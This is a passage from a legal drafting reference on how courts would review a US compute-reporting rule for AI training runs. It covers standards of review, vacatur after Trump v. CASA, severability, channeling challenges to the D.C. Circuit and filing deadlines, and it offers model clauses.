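> (j) REVIEW.—At least once every three years, the Secretary shall review the regulations and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether to change them.

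## The standard of review and the remedy for a flawed rule

A good record helps the Secretary of Commerce only if the judge leaves her some room to choose, and even a careful agency can get one part of a rule wrong. Congress can address both problems in the statute by setting the standard of review, meaning how closely a court examines the rule, and by deciding what happens to the rest of the program when the court finds a flaw.

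### Choosing a standard

| What Congress writes | What the judge does | Effect on a compute reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applies section 706 of the APA: decides legal questions herself and asks whether delegated choices were arbitrary | Protects choices that Congress expressly delegated |
| "Arbitrary or capricious" | Much the same | Little change, unless the clause leaves out the other grounds in section 706 |
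| "Substantial evidence" | Asks whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as enough | Thresholds may become harder to defend |
| "De novo" (fresh review) | Decides the matter without deferring to the agency | Can move technical choices to the judge |
| An instruction to defer | Accepts any reasonable agency reading | Most helpful to the agency, but open to constitutional attack |
| A bar on review | Dismisses the challenge | Works only for narrow, clearly described decisions |

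A statute with good delegations can reasonably omit a standard of review. A custom clause can cause trouble even if it seems harmless. The Congressional Research Service notes that more than 600 other statutes provide for review of particular agency actions, and that many lack wording like the sentence in section 706 on which *Loper Bright* rests. It is unsettled whether *Loper Bright* governs cases under those statutes. A drafter who wants an explicit clause should therefore refer to section 706 instead of paraphrasing it.

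A substantial-evidence clause is riskier because courts disagree about how much it adds. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products under a law with such a clause. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in 1991, holding that the clause required closer scrutiny than arbitrary-and-capricious review and that the EPA had not shown it chose the least burdensome option. The D.C. Circuit had decided in 1984 that the two standards require the same factual support. A compute threshold is partly a policy judgment, which evidence can do little to support, so a demand for more evidence would make the threshold harder for the Secretary to defend.

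Fresh review works well when the dispute is small. Under the Freedom of Information Act, for example, a judge decides for herself whether an agency may withhold a document. It would be much harder for her to decide how to count operations on 8-bit numbers.

The Separation of Powers Restoration Act, a House bill, would require courts to review all legal questions under the APA without deferring to agencies. It came out of committee in May 2025, according to Congress Docket's *Separation of Powers Restoration Act of 2025*. For statutes, the bill would mostly repeat *Loper Bright*. It would also cover agencies' readings of their own regulations, to which courts still sometimes defer, so the Secretary would need to write the reporting form more precisely. An express delegation should survive the bill, because a judge reading the statute afresh can still conclude that Congress gave the choice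 to the Secretary.

### Deference clauses in the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress has changed how much courts must defer to particular agencies before. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reduced deference to the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and had often declared that federal law displaced state consumer laws. Courts must now judge such decisions by their thoroughness, reasoning and consistency, and by any other factors they find persuasive. A rule that displaces a state law also needs substantial evidence on the record. In certain disputes over derivatives between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Congress told the court not to defer to either agency.

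When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it tried to increase the deference courts would give the bureau. Several agencies enforce the same consumer laws, and under *Chevron* courts often refused to defer to an agency that shared its statute with others. Dodd-Frank therefore requires courts to apply "the deference that a court affords" the bureau as if no other agency administered the law. But Congress did not specify how much deference that was. *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, so the clause now has very little effect. A compute statute that gave the Secretary "the deference due to an expert agency" would have the same weakness.

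### Whether Congress can order judges to defer

The Stop Corporate Capture Act, which Democrats introduced in the House in 2023 and the Senate in 2024, would be more direct. It would amend section 706 to require a version of *Chevron* deference for all agencies. The sponsors' summary (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Stop Corporate Capture Act*) also includes a finding that a rule's broad significance should not invalidate a delegation, which is plainly aimed at the major questions doctrine. In November 2025, Warren and Rep. Pramila Jayapal announced the EXPERTS Act, another bill to codify *Chevron* (Common Dreams, *Warren, Jayapal Introduce Bill Aimed at Curbing Corporate Meddling in Regulations*).

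Agencies would gain a lot if courts upheld such a law. The Cato Institute cites a 2017 study in which agencies won 75 percent of the time under *Chevron*, 56 percent when courts deferred only as far as they found the agency's view persuasive, and 39 percent when courts decided the question afresh. The gap probably overstates the effect of the standard, since courts chose which one to apply and may have chosen *Chevron* more often when the agency had a good case.

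Justice Thomas argued in his *Loper Bright* concurrence that mandatory deference violates Article III of the Constitution, which gives the judicial power to the courts. In his view, that power requires judges to use their own judgment about what a law means, so a judge who must accept a reading she thinks is wrong gives up part of that power. Justice Gorsuch has made a similar argument. The majority did not decide the question. The three dissenters thought *Chevron* was lawful and would presumably uphold a clause requiring deference, but the clause would also need two votes from among Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Barrett, who all voted to overrule *Chevron*.

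Defenders of a deference clause can point out that Congress already instructs judges on legal questions. Under one federal statute, singular words normally include the plural. A 1996 law on prisoners' petitions generally requires federal judges to leave a state conviction in place even if they think the state court misapplied federal law, unless the misapplication was unreasonable. Thomas could reply that the rule about plurals fixes a meaning in advance for everyone, whereas a deference clause lets one party to the lawsuit choose the meaning and change it later. He could also describe the 1996 law as a limit on when courts may grant relief, but that distinction is weak because Congress could rewrite a deference clause as a limit on relief too.

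The better reply is that Congress may define the agency's power even if it may not tell a judge how to read a statute. Suppose a state legislature lets a highway commissioner set a speed limit between 45 and 65 miles an hour, and she chooses 50. A judge who enforces that limit has read the statute himself and found that it gives her the choice, so he is not deferring to her about what the statute means. Likewise, a judge who upholds the Secretary's definition of "training run" under an express delegation has decided the legal question independently.

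An express delegation is therefore safer than a deference clause. The *Loper Bright* majority approved express delegations, so the Secretary can defend her counting method without first winning a new constitutional ruling. Using both would be worse than using the delegation alone, because developers could also challenge the deference clause under Article III and argue that Congress would not have ordered deference if it had thought the delegation was enough.

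Delegations still need careful wording, as the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026) shows. A 2020 law on surprise medical bills uses a benchmark price, the median of an insurer's contracted rates, and lets three departments set the method for calculating it. Congress required their rulemaking to "take into account" payments that are not fees for individual services. The departments considered bonuses and decided to leave them out of the calculation. A majority of the full court held that they could not, relying on those words and on the statute's reference to the "total maximum payment". Six judges disagreed because they read the law as requiring the departments only to consider such payments. The model clause on purpose and limits avoids this dispute by directing the Secretary to consider each factor "and decide what weight to give" it.

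### Bars on review

The APA does not apply where another statute precludes judicial review, so Congress could try to keep a reporting rule out of court. But courts presume that Congress intends to let people challenge agency action, and they look for clear evidence before accepting that a statute bars review.

Even an explicit bar on judicial review may cover less than it seems to. A 2011 law lets the Patent Office reconsider patents and makes its decision whether to begin a review "final and nonappealable". In *Cuozzo Speed Technologies v. Lee* (2016), the Supreme Court applied the bar to a complaint that the office had begun a review on grounds the challenger had not properly raised. In *SAS Institute v. Iancu* (2018), the office had agreed to review only some of the disputed patent claims, and the Court held that the bar did not prevent it from deciding whether the office had the power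 to do that.

Courts are even more reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee sued over his dismissal under a law that let the director fire any employee when he thought it "necessary or advisable" for the national interest. The Supreme Court held that the law barred review under the APA, but that courts could still hear the employee's constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly excluded them.

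A bar on all challenges to a compute rule would therefore encourage judges to read the bar narrowly, and companies would still bring constitutional claims. A bar on challenges to one small decision is much more likely to work. For example, the model procedure clause lets the Secretary extend a rulemaking deadline once, by up to 90 days. A lawsuit over the extension would usually outlast it, so Congress loses little by barring such suits.

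### Stays before judgment

Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone a rule while the case continues. The judge considers how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect others and the public. Temporary orders like these made up about half of the losses for new rules in Craig's study.

A developer's best argument for irreparable harm is that it cannot take back a trade secret after disclosing it. The Secretary can weaken that argument by promising to keep the reports sealed within her department until the case ends. Congress can limit the damage from a stay by requiring companies to keep the records they would need to file later. The government would then get the information late instead of losing it, although it could not use a late report to stop a theft that had already happened.

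### Vacatur after Trump v. CASA

When a court finds a rule unlawful, the usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone. That may change after *Trump v. CASA*, a June 2025 Supreme Court decision about an executive order on birthright citizenship. The Court held that federal judges probably lack authority to issue universal injunctions, which forbid the government to enforce a policy against anyone. A judge may order only what is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. In a footnote, the majority left open whether the APA authorizes vacatur.

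The dispute is over the meaning of the instruction in section 706 to "set aside" unlawful agency action. For decades, courts have understood this to mean canceling (vacating) the action, much as an appeals court cancels a lower court's judgment. Harrison (2020) argues in *Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act Does Not Call for Universal Injunctions* that it only means the judge must disregard the unlawful rule when deciding the case in front of her. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Barrett, expressed similar doubts in a 2023 immigration case, pointing out that section 703 of the APA lists remedies and does not include vacatur. Kavanaugh defended vacatur in a 2024 concurrence.

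Lower courts have mostly kept using vacatur. Within a week of *CASA*, two federal judges in Washington held that the decision did not affect it, according to Crowell & Moring's *APA Relief May Blunt Justices' Universal Injunction Ruling*. The firm's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* reports that the First Circuit later declined to limit APA relief to the identified members of an association that had sued. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit reaffirmed in the medical-billing case that vacatur is the default remedy. The government had warned of chaos if insurers had to recalculate their benchmarks, but the majority said the APA has no "too-big-to-vacate principle".

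On October 14, the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to review that decision and decide whether the APA authorizes universal vacatur and, if so, when (petition quoted in Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026)). Supreme Court Report's statistical model gave the Court a 76 percent chance of taking the case. The law professor Aditya Bamzai told Reuters that if the government wins, agencies could keep enforcing an unlawful rule against everyone who has not sued, potentially for years (quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026)).

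This would matter less for compute reports than for most rules, because the companies are few and rich. Suppose eight developers must report and two sue and win. If the judgment protects only those two, the other six can file their own lawsuits, and they probably would if their rivals no longer had to report. In the meantime, the Secretary would have reports from six developers instead of none. She might prefer not to appeal, since a loss in a higher court could end the other reports as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) describes the same worry about narrow injunctions.

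Complete relief could also be complicated, because the government would get much of the same information if a data-center operator still had to report how a winning developer used its chips. The developer would ask the court to block that part of the operator's report too, and *CASA* would probably allow it.

Congress can specify in the reporting law whether vacatur applies to everyone, which would settle what the statute authorizes but might not settle whether the Constitution allows it. Judge James Ho wrote in the medical-billing case that relief for people who have not sued is hard to reconcile with Article III, and a justice who agreed could apply that objection to an explicit clause.

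### Sending a rule back while it stays in force

A court can also return a rule to the agency without canceling it. Under a 1993 D.C. Circuit decision, judges weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption that canceling the rule would cause. This remedy suits a rule with a gap in its reasoning. If the Secretary failed to explain why recomputed operations count, she may be able to supply a good explanation within a few months, and developers could keep reporting in the meantime. The remedy makes less sense if Congress never gave her the power to impose the requirement, because a better explanation would not give her that power.

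Agencies sometimes take years to correct a flawed rule while it remains in force. Congress could prevent this by giving the Secretary a fixed period to fix the defective part, which would lapse if the Secretary missed the deadline.

### When a court rejects one field on the form

Suppose the reporting form has five fields: the operation count, the dates of the run, the location of the chips, their owner, and the results of safety tests. Eight developers file it every quarter. A court finds that the statute does not authorize the field for safety test results.

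If neither the statute nor the rule specifies whether the valid parts survive (severability), the judge asks whether the agency would have adopted the other four fields alone and whether they still work. The Federal Communications Commission lost an entire hiring rule this way in 2001. The rule let broadcasters choose between two recruitment programs. The appeals court in Washington found one of them unconstitutional and canceled both because it doubted that the commission would have adopted the other by itself. If the Secretary had written that operation counts mean little without test results, a judge could cancel the whole form. A new rule might take a year, and the government would lose 32 reports.

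With a severability clause, the court would normally strike only the fifth field, and the government would still get all 32 reports with the other four. The clause does not guarantee this result, so after *Ohio v. EPA* the Secretary should also explain why each field is useful on its own.

A clause of this kind helps much less if the court rejects the counting method, because the operation count depends on that method. The model procedure clause requires simple first reports, using any reasonable method, but only "until the first regulations take effect". A developer could argue that this duty ended permanently on that date, so the statute should say that the duty resumes if a court cancels the regulations.

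Congress also needs a severability clause for the statute itself. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an exception to the federal robocall ban violated the First Amendment, and it removed the exception but kept the ban. Kavanaugh's lead opinion relied partly on a severability clause and said courts should follow such clauses except in extraordinary circumstances. If a court held that the reporting requirement for data-center operators was unconstitutional, a similar clause would help preserve the requirement for developers.

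### A model review-and-remedy clause

The clause below leaves legal questions to the court and contains no instruction to defer. It cites the paragraphs of section 706 on arbitrary decisions, constitutional violations, lack of authority and procedural errors, but not those on substantial evidence or fresh factual review. Its test for procedural errors comes from the Clean Air Act. The 12-month period is a placeholder. If a rule is canceled, subsection (g) restores only the developers' first reports, so operators would have no duty to report until the Secretary replaced the rule.

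> **Model clause on review and remedy, written for this reference**
>
> (a) STANDARD.—A court shall review regulations under this Act in accordance with section 706(2)(A) through (D) of title 5, United States Code, and shall decide all questions of law, including the limits of each delegation to the Secretary.
>
> (b) PROCEDURAL ERRORS.—A court may set aside a regulation for a procedural error only if there is a substantial likelihood that the regulation would have been significantly different without the error.
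>
> (c) STAYS.—A court may stay only the part of a regulation that meets the requirements for a stay. A person whom a stay excuses from reporting shall keep the records needed to file the report later.
>
> (d) REMEDY.—
>
> (1) If a part of a regulation exceeds the Secretary's authority or violates the Constitution, the court shall vacate that part as to all persons.
>
> (2) If the only defect is in the Secretary's reasoning or procedure, the court may return the defective part to the Secretary and leave it in force for up to 12 months. That part then expires unless the Secretary has corrected the defect.
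>
> (e) SEVERABILITY OF REGULATIONS.—Each item of information that a regulation requires is severable. If a court rejects one item, the others remain in force unless they cannot operate without it.
>
> (f) SEVERABILITY OF THIS ACT.—If a court holds any provision of this Act, or its application to any person, invalid, the rest of the Act and its application to other persons remain in force.
>
> (g) REPORTS AFTER A COURT ORDER.—If a court order leaves no regulation in force that requires a developer to report the number of operations in a covered training run, the developer shall file the first reports required by this Act until such a regulation takes effect.
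>
> (h) EXTENSIONS.—No court may review the Secretary's decision to extend a rulemaking deadline as this Act permits, except on a constitutional claim.

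## Which court hears a challenge, and when

The model review-and-remedy clause governs how a court reviews a compute reporting rule, but it does not name the court or set a deadline for suing. The federal default rules favor challengers, because a company can usually choose among several trial courts, and a company founded long after the rule took effect can still sue. Many regulatory statutes replace these defaults with a channeling clause, which requires challengers to file in one named court, usually within a fixed time.

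### Six years from the first injury

Unless Congress provides otherwise, a company can sue the Secretary of Commerce in federal district court where the company is based, where the relevant events took place, or in Washington. A San Francisco developer that wants a Texas judge can often get one by suing alongside a company based in Texas.

A catch-all law sets a six-year time limit for most civil claims against the federal government. It covers APA claims unless Congress has set a different limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims*. The six years start when the claim "accrues". Most appeals courts that had considered the question thought a challenge to a rule accrued when the agency issued it.

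The Supreme Court disagreed in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), holding by six votes to three that the six years begin only when the rule injures the plaintiff. Corner Post, a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota, objected to a 2011 Federal Reserve rule because it thought the rule let banks charge merchants too much for debit-card transactions. Under the older reading, its time to sue ran out in 2017, a year before it opened, as Jenner & Block's *Opening the Floodgates* points out. In August 2025, a federal judge in North Dakota ruled for the store and cancelled the rule, but put his order on hold during an appeal.

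Suppose the Secretary issues a compute reporting rule in 2028, and an AI company founded in 2035 starts its first covered training run in 2036. The company would have until 2042 to sue. It could argue both that the rule exceeds the Secretary's authority and that she ignored an important comment in 2027, even if everyone who worked on the rule had left the department.

In her dissent, Justice Jackson called the decision's consequences "staggering," according to the law firm Weil. Cooley (2024) reports that the majority thought such worries were overstated because companies could always argue that a rule exceeds the agency's authority, however old the rule is. Justice Barrett added that courts hearing late challenges can often rely on earlier decisions upholding the same rule. Those decisions help less if the new company sues in a part of the country whose appeals court has never considered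 the rule.

The Regulatory Review's *Supreme Court Needlessly Expands U.S. Statute of Limitations* predicts that *Corner Post* will increase the number of lawsuits against agencies, particularly now that *Chevron* has been overruled. A compute rule would attract few new plaintiffs, since few companies train models at the scale it would cover. But a single successful plaintiff could end the rule, because a court that vacates a rule ordinarily cancels it for everyone.

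Congress can avoid this problem by starting the clock when the agency acts. The Clean Water Act, for example, gives challengers 120 days from the date of the agency's action to bring certain challenges. The Federal Reserve cited such laws to show that Congress generally prefers these deadlines. But the Supreme Court usually treats different wording as a sign of different meaning, as the Federalist Society noted. A drafter should therefore avoid the word "accrues" and name the event that starts the clock.

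### Three existing clauses

The Hobbs Act of 1950 determines which court hears challenges to certain orders from several agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Section 307(b) of the Clean Air Act does the same for the EPA's decisions under that act. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned has its own clause on where to bring challenges.

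| Law | Court | Deadline | What the clause covers | Challenges in later enforcement suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs Act | The appeals court for the challenger's home region, or the D.C. Circuit | 60 days after the agency enters the order | Certain final orders, including rules, of the listed agencies | Not mentioned |
| Clean Air Act, section 307(b) | The D.C. Circuit for national actions and usually a regional appeals court for local ones | 60 days after publication, or after new grounds arise | Final EPA actions under the act | Forbidden |
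| TikTok law | The D.C. Circuit | 165 days after enactment for the law itself, 90 days for an action under it | The law and any action, finding or determination under it | Not mentioned |

All three send cases straight to an appeals court. This usually works well for challenges to rules, because the judges rely on the agency's record and don't need a trial. It can also save time. President Biden signed the TikTok law on April 24, 2024, and the company sued on May 7. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6, and the Supreme Court affirmed on January 17, 2025, less than nine months after enactment.

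Congress could send challenges to a compute rule to the federal courts of appeals by adding the Secretary of Commerce to the Hobbs Act's list of agencies. But the Act does not mention enforcement suits, and the Supreme Court held in 2025 that district courts hearing those suits can decide for themselves whether the agency interpreted the statute correctly.

### Disputes about the right court

Parties have litigated for years over which court should hear challenges under section 307(b) of the Clean Air Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Who Can Hear Challenges to Clean Air Act Actions* (2025), Congress adopted the section's present form in 1977, after the EPA's general counsel argued for centralizing national questions in the D.C. Circuit. He thought these questions needed uniform answers and that the court knew both administrative law and the Clean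 Air Act well.

Under the section, the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to "nationally applicable" actions, and regional appeals courts usually hear challenges to local ones. But a local action also goes to the D.C. Circuit if the EPA bases it on "a determination of nationwide scope or effect" and publishes a finding that it did so.

In 2022, the EPA denied 105 petitions from small oil refineries for exemptions from a renewable-fuel requirement. Its two denial notices relied on the same reading of the law and the same theory about the fuel market. Refineries sued in several regions. Most regional courts dismissed the cases or transferred them to the D.C. Circuit, but the Fifth Circuit kept a case brought by six refineries and ruled for them. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. Calumet Shreveport Refining, L.L.C.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the case belonged in the D.C. Circuit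 because, although each denial was a local action, the EPA's nationwide reasoning was its "primary explanation" and "driver". The Court threw out the Fifth Circuit's ruling, so three years after the denials, the six refineries still had no valid decision on the denials themselves.

On the same day, in *Oklahoma v. EPA*, the justices unanimously reached the opposite result for the EPA's rejection of state plans to control ozone. The agency had rejected 21 plans in one notice and used some of the same data and methods for all of them, but facts about each state mattered more to the result, according to Howe in *Supreme Court issues two rulings specifying where challenges to EPA*. E&E News' *Supreme Court raises bar for future curbs on industrial air pollution* reports that the regional courts had already halted the federal replacement plan in 12 of 23 states. Those orders led the Supreme Court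 to suspend the rest of the plan in *Ohio v. EPA*, so the choice of court affected the whole program.

Justice Gorsuch objected in *Calumet* that judges would have to study the EPA's reasoning, which ran to more than 280 pages in that case, just to learn which court should hear a lawsuit. He wrote that venue rules, like traffic laws, should be easy to follow. The majority replied that any difficulty was "a problem for Congress". The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could drop the exception for nationwide determinations, let the EPA decide when it applies, or define a national action by the number of states or circuits it affects. Letting the EPA decide would reduce disputes but also let the agency steer cases to a court it preferred.

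Congress should send challenges to every regulation and order under a compute statute to the same court, without distinguishing national actions from local ones. Suppose the Secretary tells a company that its two sites in Texas form a single cluster. Her decision affects one company in one place, but it depends on a reading of "cluster" that applies everywhere. Under wording like that of section 307(b) of the Clean Air Act, the company and the department could spend years arguing about whether the decision is national or local. There is also less reason for regional review here than under the Clean Air Act, because Texas has some interest in how the EPA regulates its air but little in how a Texas company counts its chips.

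### Contesting a rule in an enforcement suit

A company that misses the deadline to challenge a rule may still be able to ignore the rule and, when the government seeks a penalty, argue that the rule is unlawful. The leading case is *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a private lawsuit about junk faxes.

McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued McKesson, a health-care company, on behalf of everyone who had received its unsolicited faxed advertisements. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the federal ban on unsolicited fax advertisements did not cover faxes received through an online service. Nobody challenged the commission's order under the Hobbs Act. The trial judge considered himself bound by it, which reduced the lawsuit to 12 faxes and $6,000 in damages. Seven federal appeals courts had treated the commission's orders as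 binding, according to the law firm Troutman.

The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the trial judge had to interpret the law himself. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that Congress can forbid courts to review a rule in an enforcement proceeding, but only if it does so expressly, as it did in the Clean Air Act. He counted private lawsuits like McLaughlin's as enforcement proceedings. The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of agency orders. The majority read those words to mean that only an appeals court may issue a judgment declaring an order valid or invalid. A trial judge who disagrees with the agency while deciding whether a defendant broke the law does not issue such a judgment.

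The majority contrasted the Hobbs Act with a 1942 law on wartime prices. That law also gave one court exclusive jurisdiction to "determine the validity" of price rules, but a second sentence forbade every other court to "consider the validity" of those rules. Congress left out the second sentence when it wrote the Hobbs Act eight years later. Justice Kagan thought that sentence was redundant, since "exclusive" already means that no other court may decide. She warned that companies could now "ship first, litigate later". In her example, a company flies plutonium around the country in violation of a safety rule and challenges the rule only if it gets caught.

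Kavanaugh replied that many companies would rather challenge a rule at once than risk ruinous liability. Whether a developer would do so with a compute reporting rule depends on the penalty. The reporting section of the July FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million a day, so a developer that withheld a report for a year and then lost could owe $365 million. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine is $10,000, so a developer would lose very little by ignoring the rule and waiting.

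Without an express bar, a judge in Texas could reject the Secretary's definition of "training run" in a penalty case even if the D.C. Circuit had upheld it. A developer that had already lost in the D.C. Circuit usually could not raise the same argument again, but a different developer could. An express delegation would help the Secretary in Texas too, but the judge would still decide whether the definition fell within it. The Secretary might also have to defend her reasoning again, because the majority noted that defendants may be able to argue that a rule is arbitrary as well as unauthorized.

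### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has a channeling clause for emergency orders, which can halt work on a dangerous model. Section 8(k) gives the federal district court in Washington, D.C., exclusive jurisdiction over lawsuits challenging these orders. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, and the losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless a court suspends it.

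A trial court is a reasonable choice here because one judge can hold a hearing within days, and the developer may want to call witnesses about what its model can do. The clause also specifies one court for every order, which avoids the problem in *Calumet*, though other parts of the clause are less carefully drafted.

#### Provisional orders

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. Except for certain constitutional claims, no court may review the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the provisional order expires without a final one, the developer never gets that review. A developer renting 32,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay about $69 million while the chips sat idle for 45 days.

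Under the bill, the Secretary can issue another provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different. But Congress should also let the developer ask the trial court for review after a week or two, by which time the Secretary ought to be able to explain the order to a judge.

It is also unclear whether a developer can contest a provisional order when the government sues it for a violation. The bill bars courts from reexamining an order's validity in an enforcement action, but that bar mentions only final orders. The government would rely on a separate provision that no court may "review, enjoin, set aside, suspend, limit, or stay" a provisional order before a final one. The developer could answer that, under *McLaughlin*, "review" should mean a form of relief like the other items on the list, so the judge could still consider whether the order was lawful before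 imposing a penalty. The government probably has the better argument, but at up to $10 million a day, a 45-day violation would put as much as $450 million at stake.

#### No deadline for suing

Section 8(k) sets a deadline for appeals but none for the original lawsuit, so the six-year default would apply. A developer that wanted to resume work would sue at once, since a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. The missing deadline matters more for penalties. If the government seeks a penalty a year after an order has lapsed, the developer cannot challenge the order's validity in that action, but it could file a separate lawsuit in the same court and ask the judge to decide the lawsuit first. A 30-day deadline for challenging final orders would prevent this.

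#### Constitutional claims in any federal court

The bill lets any federal court that otherwise has jurisdiction hear a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore ask a judge in San Francisco to hold the emergency power unconstitutional while a provisional order is still in force. The exception does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order violated the developer's rights, so the developer's lawyers would try to present such a claim as a challenge to section 8 itself.

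This exception resembles the result in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), in which Axon argued that the Federal Trade Commission's structure was unconstitutional. By law, challenges to the commission's orders go to an appeals court after the commission finishes a case. The Supreme Court let Axon sue in a trial court first, because an appeals court could cancel an order afterward but could not undo the harm of going through an unlawful proceeding. The Court applied the test from *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994), under which courts consider the law's wording, structure and purpose, and whether the challenger can still get meaningful review. The mining company in *Thunder Basin* lost because it could raise its objections to a mine-safety law later, in the appeals court.

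Congress has more freedom than the FRONTIER Act's drafters used. *Axon* dealt with what a court should infer when Congress has not mentioned constitutional claims. The TikTok law sent all challenges, including constitutional ones, to the D.C. Circuit, which heard the company's free-speech claim before the ban took effect. A statute can do the same if it says so explicitly and lets companies sue early enough.

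### Challenges to the FRONTIER Act's rules

Section 3 of the July bill, which contains most of the rulemaking powers, does not name a court for challenges to rules. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions court review only for emergency orders. The default rules on where and when to sue would therefore apply to challenges to rules on safety frameworks, private verifiers and compute thresholds. An emergency order against one company would go before a judge within days, but companies could challenge an industry-wide rule for years, in many different courts.

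Enforcement by state attorneys general makes conflicting decisions more likely. According to the summary, those who opt in can enforce the bill's reporting and verification duties alongside the U.S. Attorney General. If officials in California and Texas each sued a developer over the same rule, each developer could argue that the Under Secretary had misread the act. The judges could disagree, and the two cases would go to different appeals courts.

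The same defaults would apply to rules under the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act if the enacted text named no court. They would work particularly badly for the MONITOR Act's licensing system, because a developer denied a license would want a decision within weeks. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, a limit on how fast capabilities may grow would do little good if one court upheld it and another suspended it.

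### One court or many

Sending every challenge to a single appeals court is especially useful for compute reports because the government needs to compare them. If a court in California required developers to count recomputed operations and a court in Texas did not, the reported totals for two identical training runs could differ by a third. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court's Clean Air Ruling Risks Enforcement Divide* (2025) reports that legal observers warned of this kind of regional variation in clean-air rules after the *Oklahoma* ruling.

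The D.C. Circuit also has relevant experience. It hears many disputes about technical rules, and Congress has made it the court for challenges to foreign terrorist designations, which, like a compute rule, can rest on classified evidence. Using the D.C. Circuit is simpler than having other appeals courts learn to handle such evidence.

The main drawback of channeling challenges to the D.C. Circuit is that other appeals courts cannot disagree with it. The Supreme Court often takes a case because two appeals courts have reached different results, and the later court has been able to consider the earlier one's reasoning. The majority in *McLaughlin* worried that channeling could "insulate agencies from circuit splits". If the D.C. Circuit misread a compute statute, its mistake could stand for years. But the Supreme Court does not need a split to take an important case. It took the TikTok case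 from the D.C. Circuit without one, and *Loper Bright* also came from that court.

A second objection is that using a single court makes the program depend on that court's judges. E&E News' *Supreme Court sides with states in ‘good neighbor’ pollution case* notes that regional courts in Republican-leaning areas often have a reputation for being friendlier to states and industry. Companies may therefore see the choice of Washington as a favor to the agency. The long-term advantage is harder to predict, because new presidents appoint new judges and the same court would hear a challenge if a later Secretary repealed the reporting rule.

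The Hobbs Act offers a compromise in which a single court reviews each rule, but different rules can go to different courts. Companies can sue in different regions, and if they do so within 10 days of the agency's order, a judicial panel draws one court at random to hear all the cases. The draw can affect whether a rule stays in force. In 2021, challengers filed cases in all twelve regional appeals courts against a federal rule requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule. The draw then sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit, which reinstated it, and the Supreme Court blocked it again four weeks later.

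The D.C. Circuit is the better choice for compute reports. The main challengers would be a handful of companies that can easily afford to litigate in Washington, and having several courts consider the question is less useful when so few companies are involved.

### Companies that arrive too late

A short deadline for challenging a rule is hardest on companies founded after the deadline has passed. A 1942 price control law gave sellers 60 days to object to a new price rule through a special procedure. Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, did not object in time and then sold beef above the maximum price. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction even though the trial judge had not let him argue that the price rule was invalid.

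The Court would probably be more careful now. The majority in *McLaughlin* noted that Congress wrote the price law in wartime, when quick and final rulings mattered most. It also said that barring a defense raises "significant questions" of due process, especially if the defendant did not exist when the agency issued the rule. Kagan, who would have enforced the Hobbs Act's deadline against McLaughlin, also made an exception for new businesses. She relied on section 703 of the APA, which lets a defendant challenge a rule in an enforcement suit if the defendant had no earlier "adequate" opportunity to do so.

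The majority also quoted a 1978 opinion by Justice Powell, who thought it unrealistic to expect small contractors to follow the *Federal Register*. That concern is weaker for compute reporting. At $2 an hour for each H100, a 10²⁶-operation training run costs about $140 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford a lawyer to read the *Federal Register*. However, a company founded in 2035 could not have challenged a rule in 2028.

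Congress can give newcomers their own 60 days to sue, starting when the rule first requires them to report. This should add little to the government's burden if they must all sue in the D.C. Circuit, because once that court has upheld a rule against an argument, it will normally reject the same argument quickly. Under the default, a newcomer could look for a court that had never heard the argument.

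The exception needs a limit, because an established developer could create a subsidiary to get another chance to sue. In the debit-card case, two trade associations sued first and added Corner Post as a plaintiff only after the government argued that their suit was too late. A compute statute can deny the extra time to any company whose affiliate could have sued earlier.

### A model channeling clause

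The clause below sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, including constitutional ones, but sets no special deadline for claims that the act itself is unconstitutional. The 60-day filing period starts on the date of publication or service, which avoids disputes over when a claim "accrues". Subsection (d) uses the words "consider the validity" because the *McLaughlin* majority treated them as a clear bar to review. The subsection also mentions the Secretary's reading of the act, so that a defendant can't present the same objection as a question of interpretation. The bar applies only to defendants who had a fair chance to sue, and criminal defendants can still contest a rule at trial.

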